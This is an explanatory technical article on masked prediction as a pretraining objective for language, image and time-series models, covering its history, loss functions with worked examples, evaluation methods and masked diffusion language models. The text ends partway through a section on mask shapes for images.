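# Masked prediction as a pretraining objective for language, images and time series

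## What masked prediction is and where it came from

Masked prediction is a way to train a neural network on unlabelled data. A program hides part of each input, the network predicts the hidden part from the rest, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. This is a form of self-supervised learning, because the hidden parts serve as the right answers. The method works on text, images and time series (measurements in order of time), and the trained network is usually meant to be reused for other tasks.

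*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses the sentence "my dog is hairy" as an example. To predict the last word when it is hidden, a network must have learned that an adjective often follows "is" and that people remark on the hair of dogs. The other words don't determine the answer, since "hungry" fits just as well, so the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the hidden word.

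In *Context Encoders*, Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) have a network fill in a square missing from the middle of an image, such as a photograph of a building. The network can fill in bare wall from the colour of the wall around it, but to fill in a window it must continue the pattern of the other windows on the façade and have learned what a window looks like.

The third example is a heart-rate record. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of data from wearable devices, divides a day into 1,440 minutes, so hiding an hour removes 60 values in a row. While the wearer sleeps, a straight line from the last reading before the gap to the first one after it will be close to the hidden values. If the wearer went for a run and recovered within the hour, the line misses the rise. The network then has to infer the run from other sensors, such as the movement sensor, and must have learned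 how quickly a heart speeds up and settles. *Representation Learning for Wearable-Based Applications in the Case of Missing Data* (2024) similarly reports that straight-line filling is enough for skin temperature, which changes slowly, but that heart rate needs a trained network unless the gap is short.

Masked text, images and time series all contain easy gaps, which a network can fill by copying or averaging their neighbours, and hard gaps, which require some knowledge of what the data describes, such as dogs, windows or hearts. Much of the method's history consists of attempts to remove the easy gaps.

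### The parts of the method

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An image model cuts the picture into patches, which are small squares of perhaps 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. In a time series, a patch is a short stretch of the record. The model in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) uses 20-minute patches from one sensor, so the hidden hour would take up three patches.

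The encoder network turns these units into representations. A representation is a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the unit and its surroundings, so the word "bank" gets different vectors beside "river" and "loan". The decoder turns representations into predictions of the hidden units. BERT's decoder is little more than an output layer, while image models often use a larger one. After training, users normally discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

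Most of these encoders are transformers, networks built from layers of attention. For each unit, an attention layer computes how much weight to give every other unit, then mixes their vectors in those proportions. The calculation doesn't favour either direction, so the network can use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it. This is also why the words to be predicted must be hidden. If a two-sided network had to predict every word of an intact sentence, its first layer would mix information about "hairy" into the vector for "dog", and its second layer could pass that information back to the position of "hairy". Devlin and colleagues describe this as letting a word indirectly "see itself". Removing the word from the input prevents this.

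Training a network to predict masked units is the pretraining stage. The downstream task comes afterwards and has its own data, usually labelled. One example is sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Pretraining takes far more computation than adapting the network to a downstream task. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT for four days on 3.3 billion words of text, and adapting it to any of their downstream tasks took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google processor for machine learning.

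Wearable records have gaps even before any readings are hidden, because people take devices off and batteries run out. A prediction for an hour that the device never recorded cannot be checked, so *OpenMHC* hides only readings that exist, and the 2026 wearable model counts errors only where the true value is available.

### From the cloze test to masked time series

The idea behind masked prediction comes from the "cloze procedure", a readability test that Wilson L. Taylor published in 1953. People try to restore words deleted from a passage, and the more they restore, the more readable the passage is. Matuschak, in notes on Taylor's *“Cloze Procedure”* (2022), traces the name to "closure" in Gestalt psychology, the tendency to perceive a broken circle as a whole one. Matuschak also stresses that Taylor's deletions are random and mechanical, unlike those in the familiar school exercise, where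 an examiner picks the blanks to test particular facts. Masked prediction kept the random deletion but uses it to train a model instead of to measure a text's readability.

In machine learning, masked prediction began with autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a representation and then reconstruct the input from it. An autoencoder can do this well and still learn little beyond compression. In 2008, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues made the task harder in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*. They corrupted part of the input and trained the network to recover the original, so that the representation would have to be robust to the corruption. They already intended this as a first stage of training for deep networks, using unlabelled data. According to *A Survey on Masked Autoencoder for Visual Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues,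 2023), they corrupted small images of handwritten digits by blanking up to half of the pixels at random.

Scattered missing pixels are mostly easy to fill in from their neighbors. Pathak and colleagues pointed this out in 2016 and instead removed whole regions, up to a quarter of the image, so that the nearest pixels gave few hints. Their model, called a context encoder, had to predict roughly 15,000 missing values per image. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and was the standard design for images at the time.

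BERT, which Google released in 2018, applied the idea to transformers and to text on a large scale. It selects 15% of the tokens at random and predicts only those, whereas a denoising autoencoder rebuilds the whole input. Devlin and colleagues named the task masked language modelling and said Taylor's test inspired it. The pretrained network set records on eleven language tasks, and masked prediction became a standard way to pretrain language encoders.

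Masked prediction took three years longer to succeed with images than with language. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons for the delay. Convolutional networks work on regular grids and have no natural place for a marker that means "missing". Images are also far more redundant than sentences, so a few hidden patches are easy to fill in. And individual pixels, unlike words, carry almost no meaning. The vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches, removed the first obstacle in 2020, but early attempts to apply BERT's approach to it still lagged behind other methods.

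Two 2021 papers addressed the remaining obstacles in different ways. *BEiT*, by Bao, Dong and colleagues, gave images something like words. A separate network, trained beforehand, assigns each patch a code from a fixed vocabulary, and the encoder predicts the codes of the hidden patches. The masked autoencoder (MAE), by Kaiming He and colleagues, predicts pixels instead of codes. It hides 75% of the patches so that few hidden patches have enough visible neighbours to copy from. Its encoder processes only the visible quarter, which reduces the computation needed for training.

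Histories of the field differ on who introduced masked prediction for images. *Masked Modeling for Self-supervised Representation Learning on Vision and Beyond* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits MAE with formally introducing masked image modelling, though BEiT had proposed a task of that name five months earlier. Zhang and colleagues date masked autoencoders back to 2008. *Masked Image Modeling* (Hondru, Croitoru and colleagues, 2025) treats the work of 2008 to 2016 as somewhat separate, because researchers then framed the problem as removing noise. The task itself changed less than these accounts suggest, and the biggest changes were to the network and the size of the gaps.

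Zerveas, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) meanwhile applied masked prediction to time series in *A Transformer-based Framework for Multivariate Time Series Representation Learning*. They trained a transformer on records with several variables, such as the temperature and humidity of the rooms in a house. A network can estimate a single missing reading just by repeating the one before it or averaging the two beside it, so they hid runs of readings, three long on average. They chose the runs separately for each variable, which lets the network use what the other variables recorded at the same moment.

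Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, changed the unit being hidden instead of the length of the gap. They argue that a single time step does not have meaning the way a word does, so their model, PatchTST, groups neighbouring steps into patches and hides whole patches. During pretraining the patches do not overlap, because a visible patch would otherwise contain part of a hidden one. Patches also reduce computation, because attention compares every unit with every other. In one of their forecasting set-ups, 336 time steps become 42 patches, which cuts the comparisons from about 113,000 to about 1,800.

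### Next-token prediction and contrastive learning

The main alternative for text is next-token prediction, also called causal language modelling, which OpenAI's GPT models use. The network predicts each token from the tokens before it, and its attention layers block all later tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that both methods remove part of the data and predict it, so next-token prediction can be seen as a special case of masked prediction in which the gap is always at the end. A causal model must predict "dog" from "my" alone, while a masked model can also use "is hairy". Devlin and colleagues argue that this restriction does most harm in tasks such as finding the answer to a question within a passage, where the evidence may lie on either side. But a causal model learns from nearly every token. In a sequence of 512 tokens it makes about 511 predictions where BERT makes about 77, and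 Devlin and colleagues found that BERT needed slightly more training steps to converge. A causal model can also write text by repeatedly predicting the next token and appending it, whereas a masked model has no built-in order for generating tokens.

For images, the main rival to masked prediction was contrastive learning, which dominated the field from about 2019 to 2021. It trains an encoder by comparing images rather than reconstructing them. A program makes two altered views of each image, for instance by cropping it differently and shifting its colours, and training pulls the representations of the two views together while pushing those of different images apart. The choice of alterations therefore determines what the encoder learns to ignore. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, found that the combination of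 alterations was critical to their method, SimCLR, and that it gained from large batches, which supply more images to push apart. With cropping as the only alteration, SimCLR's accuracy falls by 28%, according to He and colleagues, whereas MAE works reasonably well with no alterations because each new random mask creates a new exercise. This matters for data where safe alterations are hard to identify. Stretching a heart-rate curve upwards, for example, may make a resting person appear to be exercising. Hondru and colleagues describe a family of methods that combine the two approaches by hiding patches in one view and training its representation to match that of the intact view.

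### How researchers test a pretrained encoder

Researchers test encoders on labelled data because a low error on hidden patches does not prove that an encoder is useful for anything else. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) lists three standard tests, in order of complexity: k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), the linear probe and full fine-tuning.

A k-NN test keeps the encoder's weights fixed, trains no classifier and takes little compute. The tester computes a representation for every labelled example, then gives each new input the most common label among its nearest neighbours. The test shows whether inputs of the same class lie close together, but it can miss information that contributes little to the distance. Dimensions with large values may dominate the distance, so the result can depend on whether the tester first rescales the representations.

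A linear probe also leaves the encoder fixed, but trains a classifier on top that computes one weighted sum of the representation's numbers for each class. Because it learns the weights, it can use a few informative dimensions and ignore the rest. A high score means that flat boundaries separate the classes. If the score is low, the encoder may have discarded the information, or it may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

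Fine-tuning trains the encoder further, together with a new output layer, so all the weights change. It is the evaluation closest to common practice, and it can use information that a linear probe misses. But it is a less direct measure of the pretrained representations, because training on the labels changes them. A fine-tuned score means little without the score of the same network trained from scratch on the same labels.

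The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two pretraining methods. *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024) compared a masked autoencoder with DINO, a method that matches altered views of an input, on recognising activities from sensor data. With linear probes, DINO scored 50.3% and the masked autoencoder 49.4%, both below the 53.2% of a network trained with labels alone. After fine-tuning, the masked autoencoder scored 68.5% and DINO 66.2%, both above that network.

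Kaiming He and colleagues observed the same reversal on images and looked for its cause by unfreezing the encoder a little at a time. Retraining only the last of MAE's 24 blocks raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. Part of this gain could come from having more weights to train. But MoCo v3, a contrastive encoder that had beaten MAE on the linear probe, fell behind it when both were partly retrained, which supports their view that MAE's features are strong but not linear.

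Reporting habits follow the same divide. *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023) notes that work on contrastive and related methods tends to favour linear probes, while work on reconstruction tends to favour fine-tuning. Each group therefore tends to prefer the test on which its own encoders look better, so a comparison that reports only one of the two tests deserves some suspicion.

Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest check of the tests themselves in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*. They ranked 26 pretrained models by each test on ImageNet, the image collection used for pretraining, and measured how well each ranking predicted the models' order on eleven other datasets. Linear probes did best on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85, followed by k-NN at 0.84. Fine-tuning on a small share of the ImageNet labels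 best predicted results after fine-tuning on new data. Rescaling the representations made a large difference for some models, especially masked ones.

These results seem to conflict with He and colleagues' statement that linear probing and fine-tuning are largely uncorrelated, but the two groups compared different things. He and colleagues mostly varied the settings of a single method, while Marks and colleagues compared many methods on two network designs. Marks and colleagues attribute most of the gap between reconstructive and contrastive training to those designs. The safest way to choose an encoder is to test it as it will be used, with frozen weights if they will stay frozen, or by fine-tuning on a small labelled sample if it will be fine-tuned.

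## The training objective, with worked examples in each kind of data

All of these tests come after pretraining. During pretraining, an optimiser shifts the network's weights slightly at each step to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions for the hidden units are from the truth.

Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the units of an input, $M$ for the set of hidden positions and $x_V$ for the visible units. The objective is then

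$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,M}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \ell\big(\hat{x}_i(x_V),\, x_i\big)\right]$$

where $|M|$ is the number of hidden units, $\hat{x}_i(x_V)$ is the network's prediction for unit $i$, $\ell$ is the error on one unit, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over training inputs and random masks. Some papers add up the errors instead of averaging them, as *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) does. If the number of gaps never changes, the two versions differ only by a constant factor. If it varies, they are different objectives.

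For tokens, the error is the cross-entropy, $\ell = -\log p(x_i \mid x_V)$, where $p(x_i \mid x_V)$ is the probability the network gave to the original token. For a patch of $d$ pixel values or readings, it is usually the squared error, $\ell = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(\hat{x}_{ij} - x_{ij})^2$. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the best-known models by the error they use. BERT uses cross-entropy, and so does BEiT, because it predicts codes from a fixed vocabulary. MAE uses squared error, and SimMIM, another masked image model, uses the absolute difference.

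### One training step on a sentence, an image and a time series

Masking the second and fifth tokens of the five-token sentence "my dog is very hairy" gives the network the input "my [MASK] is very [MASK]", where [MASK] is a learned placeholder called the mask token. At each masked position, the network computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, about 30,000 in BERT. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

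If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.20 in the first gap and "hairy" a probability of 0.05 in the second, the two losses are 1.61 and 3.00 using natural logarithms, and their average is 2.30. The three visible tokens don't contribute to the loss. Exponentiating the average loss gives the perplexity, here 10, which means the network was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of 10.3 and a perplexity of 30,000.

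The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a token's score is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct token, and the predicted probability for every other token. In the first gap, the gradient is −0.80 for "dog" and, if the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.15, +0.15 for "cat". The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of "dog" and lowers that of "cat", even though "my cat is very hairy" is also a good sentence. Other sentences in the training data raise the score of "cat" again, and over many steps the predicted probability of each word settles near its real frequency in such contexts.

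In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, MAE hides 147 of the 196 patches and passes the other 49 to the encoder. The decoder takes the encoder's representations of those 49 patches, together with 147 copies of the mask token marked with their positions. It predicts 768 numbers for each hidden patch (three colour values for each of 16 by 16 pixels), or 112,896 for the whole image.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, and the predictions are off by 0.1 throughout 100 of the hidden patches and by 0.3 throughout the other 47. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, and the loss is (100 × 0.01 + 47 × 0.09) / 147, or about 0.036. The 47 patches with the larger error account for 81% of the loss. Under SimMIM's absolute error they would account for 59%, so squared error concentrates training more on the patches with the worst predictions.

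For time series, the example is MOMENT, a family of models from Goswami, Szafer and colleagues (2024). Each model takes exactly 512 readings of one variable, subsampling longer series and padding shorter ones with zeros on the left. It first subtracts the series' mean and divides by its standard deviation, a step it reverses on the output. It then cuts the series into 64 patches of 8 readings and hides a random 30% of them, about 19 patches or roughly 152 readings. A linear layer turns each visible patch into a vector, and a learned mask vector replaces each hidden one. All 64 vectors go through a transformer encoder, and a small output layer converts each result back into 8 readings. The loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches only.

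If the series is a heart rate with a mean of 70 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 10, a hidden reading of 90 becomes 2.0 after rescaling. A prediction of 1.5, or 85 beats per minute, adds a squared error of 0.25. MOMENT trains on a mixture of health, engineering, weather and financial data, so without rescaling, series with large values would dominate the loss.

Goswami and colleagues trained MOMENT models of 40, 125 and 385 million parameters, with 6, 12 and 24 layers respectively, from random weights. They made two passes over the data in batches of 2,048 series, using the Adam optimiser with a weight decay of 0.05, and lowered the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 along a cosine curve. They also added a second kind of position signal by accident and kept it because later experiments showed it improved the predictions. MOMENT processes each variable in a record separately,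 so unlike the model of Zerveas and colleagues, it cannot use a movement sensor to fill a gap in a heart-rate record.

### What a perfect predictor outputs

Neither loss can usually reach zero, since the visible units rarely determine the hidden ones. Fix one visible context, and let $p(x)$ be the true probability that the hidden token there is $x$. If the network outputs the probabilities $q(x)$, its average cross-entropy is

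$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of $p$, which depends only on the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$. It is never negative, because $\ln z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the true conditional distribution. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the loss on average compares the network's output with the whole distribution, even though each training example supplies only one correct token.

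Under squared error the network has to commit to a single value $a$. If the hidden value has mean $\mu$ in this context, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-a)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(x) + (a-\mu)^2$$

The variance is beyond the network's control, and the other term vanishes at $a = \mu$. A perfect predictor outputs the conditional mean.

Suppose a hidden reading is 0 or 10 with equal chance. Under squared error, the best guess is 5, even though that value never occurs. Its error is always 25, while guessing 0 or 10 gives an average error of 50. If the network instead treats 0 and 10 as two entries in a vocabulary and trains with cross-entropy, the best prediction gives each value 50%, which matches the true probabilities. Its loss is 0.69, compared with an average of 1.20 for a network that puts 90% on either value. The median minimizes average absolute error. In this example, any guess from 0 to 10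 gives the same average, but if 10 were slightly more common, the best guess would be exactly 10.

Masked image models produce blurred pictures for the same reason. The visible patches may show that a hidden patch contains the dark edge of a window without showing exactly where. The average of the possible edges is a grey ramp, which has a lower expected squared error than any sharp edge. Pathak and colleagues noticed this averaging in 2016 and added a second loss that penalised unrealistic-looking patches. In a heart-rate record, if the wearer was equally likely to be resting at 60 or running at 140, the prediction that minimises expected squared error is 100, which is wrong in both cases.

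A blurred reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an encoder has learned little. To output 100, the network must have learned that a run was possible and how likely it was. But squared error trains it to output only the average of the two possibilities, so the best output would also be 100 for a steady walk at 100. Predicting codes, as BEiT does, removes this limitation for a single patch, and other models predict representations instead of raw data.

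The entropy and the variance set a minimum for the loss. If the loss levels off at 1.8, the network may have stopped learning, or the gaps may be too ambiguous for the loss to go lower. Hiding more of the input generally raises this minimum, so losses at different mask ratios are not comparable.

### The cost of predicting each gap separately

When several tokens are missing, the network outputs a separate distribution for each. The probability that it gives to a whole filling is the product

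$$p(x_M \mid x_V) = \prod_{i \in M} p(x_i \mid x_V)$$

which treats the hidden tokens as independent of one another once the visible ones are known. Take "she flew to [MASK] [MASK]", and suppose that the missing words are "New York" or "Los Angeles", equally often. A perfect predictor gives "New" and "Los" 0.5 each in the first gap, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. If a program draws the two words separately, it gets "New Angeles" a quarter of the time and "Los York" another quarter. More training cannot fix this, because each of the two distributions is already correct.

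Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, measured how much this assumption worsens BERT's predictions. They hid two tokens at a time in 1,000 examples from each of two English datasets, then computed the perplexity of the pair under the product above and under a joint distribution that they fitted to BERT's predictions for single gaps. The assumption did more harm when the two gaps were close together. On one dataset of short sentences, with the smaller of two BERT models, the product had a perplexity of 74.7 for neighbouring tokens and the fitted distribution 21.6. For two tokens at random positions, the figures were 19.0 and 12.7.

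Filling the gaps one at a time avoids the problem. Once a program has sampled "New" and inserted it into the sentence, the network can give "York" a probability of 1. The independence assumption matters less for an encoder that will never generate text, and Torroba Hennigen and Kim do not consider it a serious limitation for learning representations.

### Conditionals that fit no joint distribution

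Filling gaps one at a time can also give results that depend on the order. A masked model can predict the first word from the second and the second from the first, but the two predictions don't have to be consistent. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example with two words, each either "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives the second word a 0.9 chance of being "yes", and the first word a 0.9 chance of being "yes" if the second is. Filling the second word first then gives "yes yes" a probability of 0.81. If the same model gives the first word a 0.1 chance of being "yes", and the second word a 0.1 chance if the first is "yes", filling the first word first gives "yes yes" a probability of 0.01. No joint distribution over the two words can match both sets of predictions.

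*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains this by counting free numbers. Two yes-or-no words have four combinations, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so three numbers fix the joint distribution. A next-token model gives three: the chance that the first word is "yes", and the chance that the second is "yes" after each possible first word. A masked model gives four, even when it fills only one gap at a time, because it predicts each word once for each value of the other. With $L$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, a joint distribution has $|V|^L - 1$ free numbers and the single-gap predictions have $L(|V|^L - |V|^{L-1})$. A perfect predictor's answers would agree because they would all come from the true distribution of the data, but a real network's answers may conflict.

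Young and colleagues measured the disagreement using sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". A model's predictions imply how much likelier "brown cats" is than "white dogs", and this ratio can be calculated by changing the animal first or the colour first. A consistent model gives the same ratio both ways. The researchers tested RoBERTa, a better-trained successor to BERT, on 7,431 such sets by calculating one of the eight probabilities in each set from the other seven. On average, the calculated value differed from the model's own by a factor of about 2.3 for the base model and 2.2 for the large one. They call their way of collecting the sets "somewhat unprincipled", so the exact factors could change with another sample.

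The disagreement also affects answers to questions. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model trained partly to fill longer gaps, changed its answer on the multiple-choice test MMLU 14% of the time when Young and colleagues changed only which parts of the input they masked. Trying up to ten mask patterns and keeping the answer with the highest probability often improved accuracy.

People who want to score a whole sentence with BERT often use the pseudo-log-likelihood, a quantity that goes back to the statistician Julian Besag in the 1970s:

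$$\mathrm{PLL}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ means every token except the $i$-th. For a sentence of five tokens, a program runs the network five times, hiding a different token each time, and adds up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens.

The result differs from the log-probability of the sentence. In the example of the two cities, "York" is certain once "New" is visible, and vice versa, so "New York" gets a pseudo-likelihood of 1 × 1 = 1. "Los Angeles" also gets 1, and the two add up to 2, though probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Both would still score 1 if New York were nine times as common, so pseudo-likelihood measures how well the words of a sentence fit together and can miss how common the sentence is.

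*Towards Probabilistically-Sound Beam Search with Masked Language Models* (2024) describes a theorem showing that single-gap predictions do determine the joint distribution if they agree with one another and every possible sequence has some chance of occurring. BERT appears to fail the first condition, and the city example fails the second because "New Angeles" never occurs.

An early attempt to treat BERT as a full language model had this problem. Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, argued that BERT is a Markov random field, a type of model that defines a joint distribution, and that it trains by pseudo-likelihood. They acknowledged that BERT's training departs from this by hiding several tokens at once. Cho later corrected the paper in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*, writing that BERT is not a Markov random field and that the mistake was Cho's alone. The 2019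 paper's method of generating text, which repeatedly hides one random token and redraws it, still produced fairly fluent sentences. Human judges rated BERT's base model 2.65 out of 4 for fluency, against 2.80 for the first GPT model.

### Masked diffusion language models

A masked model can define a proper probability for whole sentences if its training covers every mask ratio. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which introduced a model called MDLM. For each training sequence, a program draws a ratio $t$ evenly between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the gaps and divided by $t$:

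$$-\log p(x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,1)}\;\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_V)\right]$$

The left side is the negative log-likelihood of the sequence, which next-token models minimise directly. The right side is always at least as large, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood.

The bound follows from a program that starts with $L$ gaps, picks a random order and fills one position at a time. For any one order, the negative log-probability of the sentence is the sum of $L$ single-token losses. The model's probability for the sentence is the average over all orders. Since the negative logarithm of an average is never more than the average of the negative logarithms, the average loss over orders is an upper bound on the sentence's negative log-probability. When $l$ gaps remain, each is equally likely to be filled next, so the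 expected loss for that step is the mean over $l$ random gaps, which is an ordinary masked-prediction loss. Adding these means for every $l$ from 1 to $L$ gives the bound. Drawing $l$ at random and multiplying the mean by $L$ gives the same total on average, so each summed loss gets the weight $L/l$, which is 1 divided by the share of hidden tokens. Drawing $t$ instead of $l$ leads to the same result.

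For the cities, the loss with one gap is 0, because the visible word determines the hidden one. With two gaps, each word has a loss of 0.69, so the mean is also 0.69. The two means add up to 0.69, or $-\ln 0.5$, which is correct for a phrase that occurs half the time. The pseudo-log-likelihood was wrong because it uses only the easiest case, with one gap, and counts it $L$ times. In the sentence about the dog, two of the five tokens were hidden and their losses added up to 4.61. Multiplying by the weight of 5/2 gives 11.5, a rough estimate of the bound from a single mask.

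BERT's objective differs from this one mainly in its fixed masking ratio of 15%. BERT never trains on a sentence that is almost entirely masked, which is where generating text from scratch begins. On a benchmark of news text, MDLM reached a perplexity of at most 23.0, against 20.9 for a next-token model trained on the same number of tokens. The best upper bound for generating text with the original BERT was 142.9. The comparison between MDLM and the next-token model slightly favours the latter because its perplexity is exact, while MDLM's is an upper bound.

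The weight $1/t$ also makes training noisier, because a sequence with very few gaps can get a very large weight. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) evaluate their model, LLaDA, using the version with a fixed number of gaps, because that version's estimates vary less. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9% on MMLU, compared with 65.4% for Meta's LLaMA3 8B, a next-token model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

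To generate text, a masked diffusion model starts with all gaps, predicts every token, keeps some of the predictions and repeats. Keeping several at once makes generation fast but brings back the independence problem. *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (2026) bounds the divergence between real and generated text by $\varepsilon + N\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error from drawing tokens separately, $N$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon'$ is the network's average error per token. In the cities example, a perfect network has $\varepsilon' = 0$, but filling both gaps in one step still leaves a divergence of 0.69. *DiLaDiff* (2026) attributes diffusion models' failure to deliver the promised parallel generation to this error from drawing tokens separately.

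*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) surveys the partial remedies developers have found. Programs keep the most confident predictions first, and they can mask a finished token again so the network can correct it. LLaDA models now have up to 100 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, which also uses masks, has up to 35 billion. Google's Gemma Diffusion replaces tokens with random ones instead of masking them, so the network can revise any token at any step. Masked models still tend to train faster and reach better perplexities than those that use random tokens.

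### Tests of what diffusion training does to representations

Most work on these models concerns generation, but a few studies test them as encoders. Sahoo and colleagues started with a BERT-style model trained on 37 billion tokens and trained it on another 327 million with the diffusion objective. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, its average score after fine-tuning rose from 81.6 to 82.1, while the upper bound on its perplexity fell from 78 to 35. The model had learned to generate text without becoming a worse encoder. Since the extra training was less than 1% of the total, the experiment is weak evidence of how an encoder trained by diffusion from the start would perform. A next-token model trained on the same data averaged 74.9, but it was a weak baseline because it scored 47.3% on a task with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

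Larger tests use retrieval, in which a system compares the vector for a query with the vectors for documents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models*, built their encoder, DiffEmbed, from Dream, a masked diffusion model with 7 billion parameters. They report that it did 20% better at finding long documents than an encoder built from Llama3. Qwen2.5 is a fairer comparison, because Dream started from its weights. After brief training to use attention in both directions, Qwen2.5 averaged 55.9 on the same benchmark, while DiffEmbed averaged 62.2. Dream had also trained on 580 billion more tokens, so the objective may not explain the whole difference.

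*Diffusion-Pretrained Dense and Contextual Embeddings* (Eslami, Gaiduk and colleagues, 2026) converted two Qwen3 models in a similar way, training them with the $1/t$ loss on about 250 billion tokens and then with contrastive learning. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 on a multilingual retrieval benchmark, against 69.6 for Qwen's own retrieval model of that size, and 78.7 on code, against 80.1. The two teams used different data for the contrastive stage, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of diffusion training either.

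The share of hidden text also affects what a probe can read from a diffusion model. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a small experiment on LLaDA with machine translations in which people had marked the errors. The experiment used linear probes to detect segments with major errors from the vectors at the hidden positions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.66 with 10% of the tokens hidden and 0.52 with 90% hidden. Nonlinear probes scored higher, at 0.74 and 0.57 respectively.

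## Choosing what to hide and how much

The objective averages over random masks but does not specify how to draw them. BERT hides 15% of tokens, MOMENT 30% of patches and MAE 75%. Most of the difference comes from redundancy, meaning how much of a hidden unit a network can recover from the visible units beside it.

A sine wave with a period of 24 readings, $x_k = \sin(2\pi k/24)$, shows how much the length of a gap matters. If one reading is missing, the average of its two neighbours is

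$$\frac{x_{k-1}+x_{k+1}}{2} = x_k \cos(15^\circ) \approx 0.966\,x_k$$

If one reading is hidden from a sine wave that peaks at 1 and repeats every 24 readings, the average of its two neighbours is within 4% of the true value anywhere on the wave. A network can learn this rule without learning anything about the wave's period or height. The rule becomes less accurate as the gap grows. A straight line across the gap falls 13% short of the peak when the three readings around it are hidden, and 29% short when five are. If readings 1 to 11 are hidden, the readings on either side are both zero, so the line predicts zero throughout and misses the peak of 1 at reading 6. The network then has to work out the period and height from other cycles in the record. If there are no other cycles, it can't determine the height and learns nothing from the exercise.

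Raising the mask ratio lengthens the runs of hidden units, but slowly. Hiding each unit independently with probability $r$ gives runs with an average length of $1/(1-r)$, because a run continues with probability $r$ at every step. The average is 1.2 units at a 15% ratio, 1.4 at 30% and 5 at 80%. At 30%, about half of the hidden units have a visible neighbour on both sides. Hiding neighbouring units together lengthens the runs without changing the ratio, so the ratio and the shape of the mask are separate choices.

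Visible neighbours reveal more about hidden content in images than in sequences because each interior patch borders four others rather than two. With independent masking at 75%, the chance that all four neighbours are hidden is $0.75^4$, or 32%. The other 68% of hidden interior patches border at least one visible patch, from which a network can continue a colour or an edge.

### Ratios and block sizes for images

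Kaiming He and colleagues varied MAE's mask ratio and found that it affected the two main tests of an encoder differently. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.6% with 10% of the patches hidden to 73.5% with 75% hidden. Fine-tuned accuracy hardly changed at mask ratios between 40% and 80%. The ratio therefore matters most when the encoder will be kept frozen.

They also compared mask shapes. Hiding 75% of the image in a few large blocks, rather than in scattered single patches, cut linear-probe accuracy to 63.9%, and scattered patches became the usual choice. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, tried sizes in between while developing Pixio, an enlarged MAE. They pretrained a large encoder on the 13 million images of ImageNet-21K and hid square blocks of patches instead of single ones.

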